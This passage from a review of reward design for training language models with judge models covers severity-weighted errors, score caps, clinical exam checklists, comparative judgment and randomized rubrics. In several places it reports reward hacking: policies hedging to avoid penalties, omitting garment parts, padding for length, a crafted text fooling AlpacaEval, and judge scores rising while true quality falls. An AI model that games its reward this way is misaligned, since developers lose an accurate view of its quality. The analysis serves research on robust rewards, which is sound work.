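A score above ½ means the model made fewer or milder errors than the reference. Suppose the judge finds ten differences, and the model's caption has two errors of the highest severity while the reference has one mild error. With weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for the three severity levels, the reward is ½ − ½ × (3.2 − 1) ÷ 16, or about 0.43.

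The researchers trained the model with three sets of weights and counted errors on 160 images that people had described:

| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The strongest weights reduced false claims by 0.86 per caption but increased missing facts by 0.43. Whether this is an improvement depends on the reader. For someone relying on a caption to identify a medicine, one false claim could matter more than several omissions. In a separate test on 3,000 images, which compared the model's errors with the reference's, the middle weights did best and the strongest did only slightly better than equal weights.

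The method counts omissions as errors, but they are harder for judge models to mark than false claims. When two judge models counted errors in the same captions, their counts correlated at 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts. A policy can also avoid a penalty by writing "possibly" or "A or B", so *ClaimDiff-RL* adds a deduction for frequent hedging. The results in the table come from training without that deduction.

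Even with graded weights, the formula still lets correct details compensate for errors. It divides by the number of differences, so adding correct details that the reference lacks can reduce the penalty for an error. If the reference has no errors, the penalty for two severe errors is 0.1 when there are ten differences and 0.05 when there are twenty.

### Deductions that run out

For models that write small web applications, *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses deductions that depend on both the item and the severity of the fault.

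| Part of the application | Missing entirely | Wrong enough to block its use | Works, with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rule or calculation | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Visual effect | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

An application with invalid code gets 0, and one that can't run gets 0.1. For the rest, the judge adds up the deductions and the formula is:

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − penalty)

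A shopping list application that lacks one core feature and has a slight display flaw receives a penalty of 0.37 and a reward of about 0.70. The penalty does not depend on the length of the checklist, so a missing feature adds the same penalty whether the checklist has five items or thirty.

Jin and colleagues compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one. Their model passed 26.85 percent of the tests in a benchmark of interactive applications before reinforcement learning, 27.00 percent after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 33.00 percent after training with graded deductions. Partial credit is the natural remedy when most answers fail an all-or-nothing test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tests it inside ProRubric's groups.

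The comparison doesn't show how much severity itself contributed, because the graded reward also gave credit for meeting some of the items and distinguished code that could run from code that could not. A plain sum of yes/no flags would also have given partial credit, but the researchers did not test one. Using the judge's findings to locate errors helped more than moving from all-or-nothing scoring to graded deductions. When training put extra weight on the lines of code responsible for the errors in below-average applications, the pass rate rose from 33.00 to 41.25 percent.

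Jin and colleagues also cap the penalty just below 1, so an application that runs always scores higher than one that crashes. This preserves marginal deterrence against crashing but removes it among the worst applications that run. Three missing core features add up to 1.05 and reach the cap, so an application missing three scores the same as one missing ten.

A designer could avoid this with a reward that falls in smaller and smaller steps as faults add up. If the reward were 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−penalty), three missing core features would give 0.48 and ten would give 0.22. Every extra fault would still lower the reward, and no running application would score as low as a crash.

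### Severity as a ceiling

Instead of subtracting points for a serious error, a designer can limit how high the whole score may go. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, do this for software that turns document pages into text and tables. On a long page, a measure of overall similarity hardly notices one wrong digit, even if the digit changes a financial result. Their score is therefore the lower of two numbers:

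final score = the lower of (content score, severity cap)

The content score measures how much of the page the software recovered. The severity cap starts at 1 and falls by a penalty for each error, to a minimum of 0. On one page, a program added a table of percentages that was not in the document. An older measure gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score it gave a correct output. The new score was 58.7 for the output with the added table and 100 for the correct output.

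The table applies this idea to the fever case, with invented caps of 0.9 for a 10 percent overdose, 0.1 for a tenfold overdose and 0.3 for leaving out urgent care. In the last column, a wrong dose lowers the cap but no longer subtracts points from the sum.

| Answer | Flat flag | Graded deduction | Severity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long answer, no urgent care | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
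| Full answer, 10 percent overdose | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Full answer, tenfold overdose | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Only the cap scores the short answer higher than the long one, because good advice on feeding and clothing can't raise an answer's score above the cap. Unlike a veto, the cap also gives the two overdoses different scores. But an error doesn't lower the score if the content score is already below the cap, so the short answer could add a 10 percent overdose and still score 0.50.

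Doulcet and colleagues tested their scores by making one change at a time to correct outputs, having decided beforehand how much each change should lower the score. A critical error, such as a wrong value on a form, had to lower it by at least 10 points out of 100, and a major error by at least 5. A harmless change, such as writing 1,250 as 1250, had to leave it unchanged. Coding agents then revised the scoring rules, under human review, until the scores met more of these targets. The final score for formatting met the target for 96 percent of critical errors, compared with 5 percent for the earlier version of the benchmark. For tables, adding the cap raised a summary measure of agreement with the targets from 50.0 to 87.8, where 100 is perfect.

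These figures show that a severity scheme can work as its designers intend, but not that they chose the right penalties. The researchers set the targets by their own judgment and measured success on the same kinds of planted errors they had used to tune the scores. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose own software ranks first on the benchmark. The targets allow a deduction of 1 to 25 points for a minor error and require a deduction of at least 10 for a critical one, so a scoring rule could meet both and still deduct more for a typo than for a wrong amount.

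Asking a language model to compare severity did not work well. When Doulcet and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two faulty versions of it, the model preferred the version with the worse error in 29 percent of comparisons. They used a general prompt without a severity policy, so better instructions might help. Still, a training reward that used such a judge would often push the model being trained toward the worse error.

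### When the judge's error list changes every time

Severity weights can do little good if the judge finds different errors each time it looks. Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *When Rubrics Fail* with virtual try-on, where a model produces an image of a person wearing a garment from another picture. They used GRPO to train the same image model with four rewards, including a direct rating of the whole image and a weighted yes/no checklist.

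The other two rewards counted errors. In *explicit* counting, the judge listed the errors in areas such as fit and lighting and labeled each one minor or major, and a formula with fixed weights turned the list into a score. In *implicit* counting, the judge counted the errors internally and returned only a score from 0 to 1 for each area and a short summary. It was told to lower the score for every error and push it toward zero for a catastrophic one, such as a missing part of the garment. The table shows the weighted number of errors in the images after training, so lower is better.

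| Reward | Garment pictured flat | Garment pictured on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Explicit error count | 6.03 | 5.72 |
| Yes/no checklist | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Direct rating | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Implicit error count | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Explicitly counting errors did not improve results on flat garments and made the other images worse. One set of eight images, all meant to show a brown dress with long sheer sleeves, shows why. The judge listed between 0 and 17 errors per image. It found none in an image without the sleeves and gave it a perfect 1.000, but found two small errors in an image with the sleeves and gave it 0.874. Training on these scores therefore rewarded leaving out the sleeves.

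The yes/no checklist failed on the same dress because it ignored severity. It gave an image with a slightly shifted neckline the same penalty as one with a missing sleeve, because both failed the same item. Every image passed 19 of the 37 items, which were general checks for faults such as blur.

This is stronger evidence against long error lists that the judge writes from scratch than against fixed severity weights. The error measure in the table also uses fixed weights for minor and major errors. To make it stable, Ikezogwo and colleagues pool the errors that the judge finds in any image of a set, then have the judge check every image against the whole pool. The reference caption in *ClaimDiff-RL* similarly helps the judge decide what to check. Without the reference, the judge found about a third fewer false claims and little more than half as many missing facts in the same captions. Fixed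 severity weights seem to depend on the judge looking for the same errors in every answer.

The case for implicit counting is also weaker than the table's order suggests. It beat the direct rating by less than 0.1 on a measure that is itself an error count. A human study supported that measure on 25 sets of images, but participants did not compare the trained models. With implicit counting, the judge also decides how much each error counts, so nobody can check the weights in advance, as they can when the weights are fixed.

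### Confidence and severity

A judge model can supply a finer score than yes or no without listing any errors. It can give a number, as in the 0 to 100 item scores that Viswanathan and colleagues used, or a developer can read off how strongly it leans toward "yes". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study scores of the second kind:

raw score = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

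A positive score means the judge leans toward "yes", and a score far from zero means it is confident. The researchers took groups of answers with known labels for every item and measured how often the total score ranked the whole group correctly, with answers that met more items placed higher.

| Judge | Yes/no scores | Raw scores | Clipped raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31.4% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
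| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8% | 84.9% | 85.4% |

With the weaker judge, yes/no scores ranked fewer than half as many groups correctly as raw scores did. Many of these failures were ties, which the measure counts as wrong whenever one answer truly meets more items. A tie does less damage in training than a reversal, because the policy learns nothing from it instead of learning the wrong thing. Yes/no scores also lost much less accuracy when the task was to pick the best answer in a group, where the stronger judge was right 95.0 percent of the time with yes/no scores and 96.2 percent with raw scores.

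Raw scores also introduce a distortion, because the gap between a judge's average score for meeting an item and its average score for missing it varies between items. Fan and colleagues call this *reward gain imbalance*. Items with equal weights then have unequal influence, and one very confident verdict can outweigh several less confident ones. Suppose three items have equal weights. An answer that meets two of them and gets raw scores of 6, 5 and −4 totals 7, while a worse answer that meets only one and gets −3, −4 and 16 totals 9.

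Clipping the scores worked better than rescaling every item to make the gap the same. When the researchers rescaled using the true labels, the share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's random errors. Their clipping method splits all the scores in a group into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. In the example, the medians are −4 and 6, so the 16 becomes a 6 and the better answer wins by 7 to −1.

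Clipping improved the rankings only slightly but made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with three random seeds per method. The model averaged 43.3 out of 100 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training with raw scores and 52.2 after training with clipped scores. They did not train a model on yes/no scores, so the wide gap in ranking may not carry over to training.

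None of these raw scores measures how bad an error is. The true ranking in the study depends only on how many items an answer meets, and the raw score reflects how sure the judge is about each one. If a judge were certain that a dose is 10 percent too high but unsure about a tenfold overdose buried in a confusing sentence, the smaller error would lower the score more. Clipping would also be wrong for a score that did measure severity, because it would reduce the extreme penalty meant to set the tenfold overdose apart.

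## The case for judging the work as a whole

Grading each error more finely still means assessing the work one part at a time. Supporters of whole-work ratings hold that much of quality lies in choices about the whole: what the writer included, what they left out, how they ordered the material, and how well the parts fit together. Each item concerns only one part, so no set of items fully records these choices. A competent judge who reads the whole answer can take them into account and give one rating.

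In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues in detail for judging university students' work as a whole. He points out that any list of criteria is a sample of those that could apply. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and still did not have them all. Some essays will therefore be good or bad for a reason that is not on their list.

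Longer lists don't solve the problem, because qualities also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, and a sum ignores all of them. In the fever case, good advice on home care helps a parent who is also told to go to hospital, but without that instruction it could do harm by suggesting that the parent can manage at home.

Sadler proposes a two-part test for a list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The fever checklist fails the second part, since an answer that leaves the urgent-care advice until the end can still score 14 out of 14.

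In conversations with Sadler, academics described markers who form an overall view first and then adjust the marks for each criterion until the total matches it. He also reports that markers often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the criteria behind it. He didn't count how often either happens.

Dawes's evidence that a formula can predict better than doctors' overall ratings counts against judging the work as a whole. Sadler answers that such a formula can be checked against a later outcome, while an essay grade can't. But without an outcome to check against, nobody can show that the overall judgment was right either. Sadler concedes that the faults of lists don't establish a case for whole-work grading, which has well-documented faults of its own. After a run of excellent essays, markers tend to be too hard on a mediocre one. They also drift toward leniency or severity over a long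 session, and what they know of a student's personality can affect the grade.

### Clinical skills exams

Medical exams are a better test because researchers know which candidates have more training and can see which kind of score reflects it. In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations. They usually spend five to ten minutes at each one on a task such as taking a patient's history, with an actor playing the patient from a script (Wood, 2011). A physician or the actor then scores the candidate on a checklist, a rating scale or both.

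Medical schools adopted checklists to make these exams objective. Every candidate meets the same patient, and every examiner marks the same actions, which a panel of experts has agreed are essential.

Wilkinson (2018), in *How not to put the O into an OSCE*, describes an exam at his own medical school that had 20 stations with two examiners at each. The correlation between the two examiners' marks ranged from 0.37 to 0.90, depending on the station and the pair. He added more checklists to raise it, but agreement did not improve and may have fallen, and examiners complained that they hardly had time to look at the student. Agreement rose after he turned the checklists into short notes on what to look for and let examiners give overall ratings. This is one school's experience without a control group, but it contradicts the usual argument that checklists make examiners agree more.

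### Why experts lost points

The best-known evidence comes from *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, which Hodges and colleagues published in 1999. They asked 14 clinical clerks (medical students working with patients), 14 family-practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians to each conduct two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients. An examiner scored each interview on a yes/no checklist and also rated it as a whole. The experienced physicians got the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

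The usual explanation is that beginners gather facts in no particular order and hope that a diagnosis emerges, while experts form a likely diagnosis early and ask the few questions that would confirm it or rule it out. Suppose eight questions on a 20-question checklist are enough to settle the case. An expert who asks only those eight scores 40 percent, while a student who asks 16 scores 80 percent, even if the four they skip are among those eight. The checklist rewards thoroughness, much as the medical checklists in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments rewarded a model for mentioning more things.

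However, Hodges and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the three groups. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected better interviewing, or just the assured manner of an older doctor, rather than better diagnoses. With 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference in accuracy.

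An examiner who fills in both forms may also let one influence the other. Cunnington, Neville and Norman avoided this in *The Risks of Thoroughness* (1996). They tested 96 medical students at the same eight stations, scoring 39 with checklists and the other 57 with a single rating of the whole work at each station. Two examiners independently scored a subset of 39 students. The ratings were as reliable as the checklists, both between examiners and from station to station, and the two correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. The study doesn't show that ratings are more accurate, but it does show that the extra work of writing checklists didn't produce the greater reliability expected from it.

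Regehr and three colleagues (1998) studied 53 surgical residents at eight stations and found a clearer advantage for ratings. Experts' ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and corresponded better to the residents' level of training. Having the experts complete a checklist as well did not improve their ratings.

In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, scores on a knowledge test correlated at 0.27 with the overall rating and at 0.14 with the checklist. With about 140 participants, that gap could easily be due to chance. The checklist was also the least reliable of the three forms the examiners used.

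### Evidence on the other side

In 2019, Wood and Pugh asked whether the finding of Hodges and colleagues, which was based on two psychiatry stations, holds in other fields. They analyzed 27 stations from three rounds of a nine-station exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training. Only one station showed the pattern critics of checklists would expect, in which ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not.

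That is strong evidence against a general rule, though it doesn't quite repeat the original comparison. Everyone in the 2019 exam was still in training, while the doctors who lost points in 1999 had finished theirs. The shortcuts they were marked down for may take years of practice to learn.

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, that used both kinds of form in simulations. The table shows average reliability, where 1 is perfect.

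| Consistency | Checklists | Rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used a checklist or a rating scale. The two forms also usually separated trainees by level equally well, but when one did better, it was typically the rating scale. The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because an examiner who likes a performance may mark it up on every line of the form. The ratings also had an advantage between stations, because nearly all the studies used the same rating scale throughout but wrote a new checklist for each task.

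These studies provide limited evidence about whole-work ratings, for two reasons. First, the rating scales had six items on average, so most were closer to a short list of graded scores than to a single judgment. Second, almost all the tasks were technical procedures, such as surgery or endoscopy, where skipping a step is usually a mistake. In an interview, skipping a step may be a sign of skill.

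The type of task doesn't fully explain how closely checklist scores and global ratings agree, though. Khan, Khan and Cho, in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared the two for 93 students at 20 stations in Saudi Arabia. The scores shared between 35 and 87 percent of their variation, depending on the station. The figure was 40 percent at one history-taking station and 85 percent at another.

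Some of the trouble with checklists may come from yes/no marks or badly chosen items, and a designer can fix either without giving up checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that a checklist with five-point items and an overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise.

*Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014) kept the yes/no format but dropped most of the items. Four clinicians picked out the items that help tell competing diagnoses apart, and the researchers rescored 155 students' exams on those alone. Reliability rose from 0.80 to 0.92, and the actors marked the short lists more accurately (a kappa of 0.84 against 0.75). A short list like this gives no credit for routine questions, so the expert in the example above would get full marks.

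Together, the studies support a narrower claim than Hodges and colleagues' well-known one. Long yes/no lists can penalize skill when the skill is choosing what to ask, but this doesn't seem to happen at most stations in most exams.

Exam boards have nevertheless moved toward judgment. The main US licensing exam dropped its history-taking checklist because the checklist distinguished poorly between candidates. ECFMG's *Test-taking Reminders for Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Examinees* (2012), from the body that certifies foreign-trained doctors in the United States, warned that "unfocused history questions" could waste candidates' time and lower their scores. ECFMG (2011) had already announced a new form for candidates' notes, with room for at most three diagnoses, in order of likelihood and with the evidence for and against each, so candidates could no longer list every disease that might fit.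 Canada's specialist exams have also replaced checklists with rating scales, which *Competence by Design* defends as a way to reward thoughtful answers over complete ones, though it adds that rewarding completeness may be right for more junior learners.

### Choosing the better of two

People often find it hard to say whether an essay deserves 6 or 7 out of 10, but much easier to say which of two essays is better. *Comparative judgment* relies on this. Assessors see two whole pieces of work side by side and pick the better one, and many such choices by many assessors produce a scale. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives every piece a quality score:

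probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If two essays have equal scores, each wins half the time. An essay wins 73 percent of the time if it is one point ahead and 88 percent if it is two points ahead. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Because assessors don't assign numbers, it doesn't matter if some are stricter than others.

Comparative judgement can be very reliable if each piece of work is compared enough times. A reliability of 0.70 takes about 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalyzed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They also advise researchers to aim for 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7 on the standard reliability measure. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative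 judgment* recommends 41 comparisons per piece and cautions that the standard measure can be too high, for example when software chooses the pairs during judging.

Each comparison covers two essays, so 100 essays would need 500 comparisons under the lenient advice and 2,050 under the strict advice. At three minutes per comparison, that is 25 to about 100 hours of reading.

Comparisons work well for training a model with GRPO because only differences within a group of answers matter. A group of 16 answers contains 120 pairs, which take 240 calls to the judge if it compares each pair in both orders. Ten comparisons per answer would take 80 calls, and direct ratings would take 16. A 20-item checklist would take 320 calls if the judge considers each item separately, so comparisons don't necessarily require the most calls.

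High reliability doesn't show that the assessors are right. If they all favor long essays, they will agree with each other and long essays will rank higher. Comparisons also produce only a ranking, so an exam board still has to decide where on the scale a pass begins.

### When the judge is a language model

A model that rates a whole answer can detect problems that no checklist item covers, such as padding, a buried warning or an unanticipated false statement. That may be why the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments preferred the untrained model's shorter answers when it judged without the checklist, although the panel was also instructed to mark down long answers with errors.

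Whole-work ratings have had mixed results as a training reward. They beat a yes/no checklist in virtual try-on experiments by Ikezogwo and colleagues, but Viswanathan and colleagues found them worse than checklists at teaching a model to follow detailed instructions. *Rubrics as Rewards* got its best results by combining the two approaches in a single rating made with the checklist in view.

Model judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality, of which length is the best documented. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues had one model answer the same prompts in a concise and a wordy style. Its win rate against fixed reference answers was 22.9 percent when concise and 64.3 percent when wordy. Their statistical correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 percent. The AlpacaEval results in earlier sections use this correction.

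The size of the bias toward longer answers depends on the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers containing lists and lengthened them by adding reworded copies of the list entries. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the lengthened answer as better 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 percent of the time.

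Polished writing can also hide errors. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) reports that both human and model judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. To address this, Wu and Aji rated accuracy separately from language and helpfulness, which is a step back toward a list. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a correct one.

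### What makes one rating harder to game

In the fever case, a checklist always adds 0.14 to the score for the sentence about light clothing. A judge rating the whole work may credit that sentence in one answer and treat it as padding in another, so a policy can't raise its score just by collecting easy items.

But the policy can learn to please the judge instead. A trick that improves the judge's overall impression can raise the entire score, whereas one that fools a judge on a single checklist item earns only that item's weight, which is at most 5/14 of the points in the fever case. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) gives an extreme example, a fixed text, unrelated to any question, that disrupted the format of the judge's instructions. Submitted as the answer to every prompt on AlpacaEval, it won 86.5 percent of comparisons, even after the correction for length. People designed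 that text deliberately, and ordinary training might never find anything like it. Still, a judge checking for urgent care, feeds and dehydration one at a time would have had more chances to notice that the answer contained none of them.

Clinical exams have protections that training usually lacks. Wilkinson attributes the reliability of an OSCE to its many observations, not its checklists. A candidate who relies on charm has to win over a different examiner at each of 20 stations, and meets each examiner only once. In training, the same judge usually scores a policy thousands of times, so the policy can learn what that particular judge rewards.

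Using several judges from different model families would help with preferences that only one of them has, but a preference for length that they all share needs its own correction or penalty. Expertise also matters, because a judge that can't recognize a wrong dose won't lower its rating for one, even if it reads the whole answer carefully. The ratings that did so well in the study of surgical residents came from experts.

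### Explanation and appeal

One of a checklist's main advantages for students is that it gives them separate marks they can learn from and dispute. A whole-work rating lacks these marks and comes with only the reasons that the examiner chooses to add. In the heart ultrasound exam, for instance, physicians received separate checklist scores for different views and techniques, but only a single score from the overall rating.

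Sadler thinks this advantage is partly an illusion. If markers adjust the item marks to fit an overall view, the student receives a breakdown that didn't produce the grade. He would rather students learn to judge quality themselves by rating their classmates' work as a whole and then writing down their reasons. That may well make them better writers, but it gives a student who fails little basis for an appeal.

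Ratings alone also make examiners' mistakes harder to find. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015) describes a UK medical school where examiners complete a checklist for each student and also give an overall grade, from clear fail to excellent. For each station, the school fits a line relating all the students' checklist scores to their grades and sets the pass mark at the checklist score that corresponds to "borderline". The examiners' overall judgments therefore determine the pass mark, but each student passes or fails on the checklist, where individual marks can be challenged.

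The school can also see where the two scores conflict. At one station, 26 of 230 students passed the checklist without getting a clear pass overall, and 9 got a clear pass overall but failed the checklist. At another station, the figures were 8 and 25. Over four years, 15 to 20 percent of stations had either a substantial mismatch of this kind or very lopsided results among borderline students. Pell and colleagues treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate the station, because either score could be wrong. Examiners may have noticed unsafe practice that the checklist left out, or they may have misunderstood what the station was testing.

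## The case for changing or hiding what is scored

People can game a checklist only if they know which items earn points and those items stay the same long enough for them to use that knowledge. A scorer can make gaming harder by changing the items or weights from one occasion to the next, or by keeping them secret until the work is done.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for hiding what is scored to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, Bevan and Hood made the same argument about English hospitals, which were then scored on published lists of indicators.

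A published scoring rule can encourage gaming, as it did at some law schools in the United States. The magazine U.S. News ranked law schools by a weighted sum of reputation (40 percent), selectivity (25 percent), job placement (20 percent) and faculty resources (15 percent). Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010, the magazine signaled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

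### Why uncertainty spreads effort

Ederer and colleagues start from Holmström and Milgrom's model but assume the employer can measure every task. The difficulty is that workers know which task is easier for them and the employer doesn't.

Suppose a school pays a teacher by pupils' progress in arithmetic and writing. This teacher finds arithmetic easier to teach, and a unit of progress in writing takes 20 percent more effort. In the model, the burden on the teacher grows with the square of total effort:

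burden = ½ × (progress in arithmetic + 1.2 × progress in writing)²

If both subjects pay 1 per unit of progress, the teacher does best by teaching only arithmetic, because writing takes more effort for the same pay. A colleague who finds writing easier would teach only writing. In this model, even a 1 percent difference in effort makes each teacher drop a subject.

Now suppose the school announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the year to choose one subject, then pay 2.2 per unit for that subject and nothing for the other. A teacher who taught only arithmetic would have an even chance of earning nothing. The table shows the best choice for a fairly cautious teacher (risk aversion of 1 in the model).

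| | Known, equal weights | Coin toss after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Progress in writing | 0 | 0.42 |
| Burden on the teacher | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average pay for progress | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Value to the school | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The last row assumes that the school gives the weaker subject three times the weight of the stronger one. With the coin toss, the school gets a much better result for the same effort and almost the same average pay.

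### When hiding the weights helps

The coin toss works only because the teacher dislikes risk. Both subjects pay the same on average, so a teacher who cared only about average pay would still teach only arithmetic. The two possible weights must also differ enough. In this example, one subject has to pay over 20 percent more than the other, or the teacher will ignore writing whichever way the coin falls.

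Ederer and colleagues prove that a known rule is better in two other cases. The first is when the employer knows which task the worker finds easier. The school could then pay 20 percent more for writing, and the teacher would have no reason to neglect it. If the school doesn't know this, offering teachers a choice of pay rules doesn't solve the problem, because those who prefer arithmetic would choose the rule that pays more for arithmetic. The second is when the employer doesn't value balance enough to justify the extra effort, so it's more efficient to let people specialize.

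Even where hiding the weights works, it makes pay riskier. The teacher in the example earns 1.10 or 0.92 depending on the coin. Errors in measuring progress add a larger risk, because pay now depends on one test instead of two, and at more than twice the rate. If the errors in the two tests are independent, they add 2.4 times as much variance to the teacher's pay as they would if the weights were known. Cautious people want higher pay for bearing such risks. Hiding the weights is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they are very cautious and the measurements are accurate.

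The proofs compare only pay rules that, after the coin toss, add up results at fixed rates. Ederer and colleagues note that a more complicated known rule could create the same incentives at lower cost, though it might be hard to describe and understand. A joint requirement is a simple known rule that rewards balance, so a designer willing to use one instead of a sum may have less reason to hide anything.

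### England's phonics check

Since 2012, English schools have checked whether six-year-olds can read by sounding out letters. A teacher listens to each child read 40 words, half of them invented, such as "strom", and marks each word right or wrong. The check is thus 40 yes/no items with equal weights. In the first two years, teachers knew beforehand that a child needed 32 correct answers to reach the expected standard.

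In *The new phonics screening test for children* (2012), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee, plotted how many children got each mark and found an abnormal jump at 32. She feared it was "clear-cut evidence that the data have been manipulated". The spike appeared again in 2013 and, according to the teachers' magazine Tes, prompted the government to keep the pass mark secret until after the 2014 check. The results below come from the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check and national curriculum assessments at key stage 1* (2014).

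| Year | Teachers knew the pass mark | Spike at 32 | Children reaching the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | yes | yes | 58% |
| 2013 | yes | yes | 69% |
| 2014 | no | no | 74% |

The pass mark was 32 in all three years, so the spike's disappearance is good evidence that it had occurred because teachers knew the mark. A teacher who has counted 31 correct words and then hears a doubtful one knows that the child's result depends on it. Some teachers probably gave the child the benefit of the doubt, even though the department had said, in a statement reported by Tes, that it would not use the check to judge schools. Many people didn't believe this, and deevybee (2013) describes widespread fear of league tables.

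The share of children reaching the standard kept rising after the pass mark became secret, and the share with full marks rose from 11 to 15 percent. Generous marking at the borderline therefore can't explain most of the improvement since 2012. However, the figures don't show how much came from better reading and how much from practice for the check.

The secret pass mark was also easy to guess because it stayed at 32 every year. A mark that varied would have been harder to aim at. When the 2016 results came out, Schools Week again reported a steep rise around 32, though it was less steep than in the first two years. Tes described the distribution as smoother than before.

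The episode tests only part of the theory. The department hid the pass mark from the markers, whose marking had caused the spike. The figures don't show whether teachers taught a broader range of skills, which is what the two-task model is about.

### Dropping items at random

Hiding the checklist does little on its own during training. A policy normally has no access to its checklist, but it still learns to exploit the scoring because the same items earn points thousands of times. Researchers who want to make this harder therefore have to change the items or weights during training.

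Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, do this by leaving out part of the list at random:

1. At each training step, the method picks a fraction of the prompt's items to drop, such as 30 or 50 percent, but always keeps at least three.
2. The judge marks the policy's 16 answers as usual.
3. The score counts only the items that remain. All 16 answers are scored on the same items, so GRPO can still compare them.
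4. The next step draws a new selection. Tests always use full lists.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to test questions from HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores for the largest model rose and then fell. On medical questions, they peaked at 31.2 around step 240, while the training judge's scores kept climbing to 72. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

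| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran most setups once. When they repeated the 4B medical run that dropped half the items, the average score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than training without dropout. At 8B, dropping 60 percent of the items gave a slightly worse medical score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

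Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8 in science and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine. A developer who can afford a strong judge to find the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford one, because it adds no calls to the judge.

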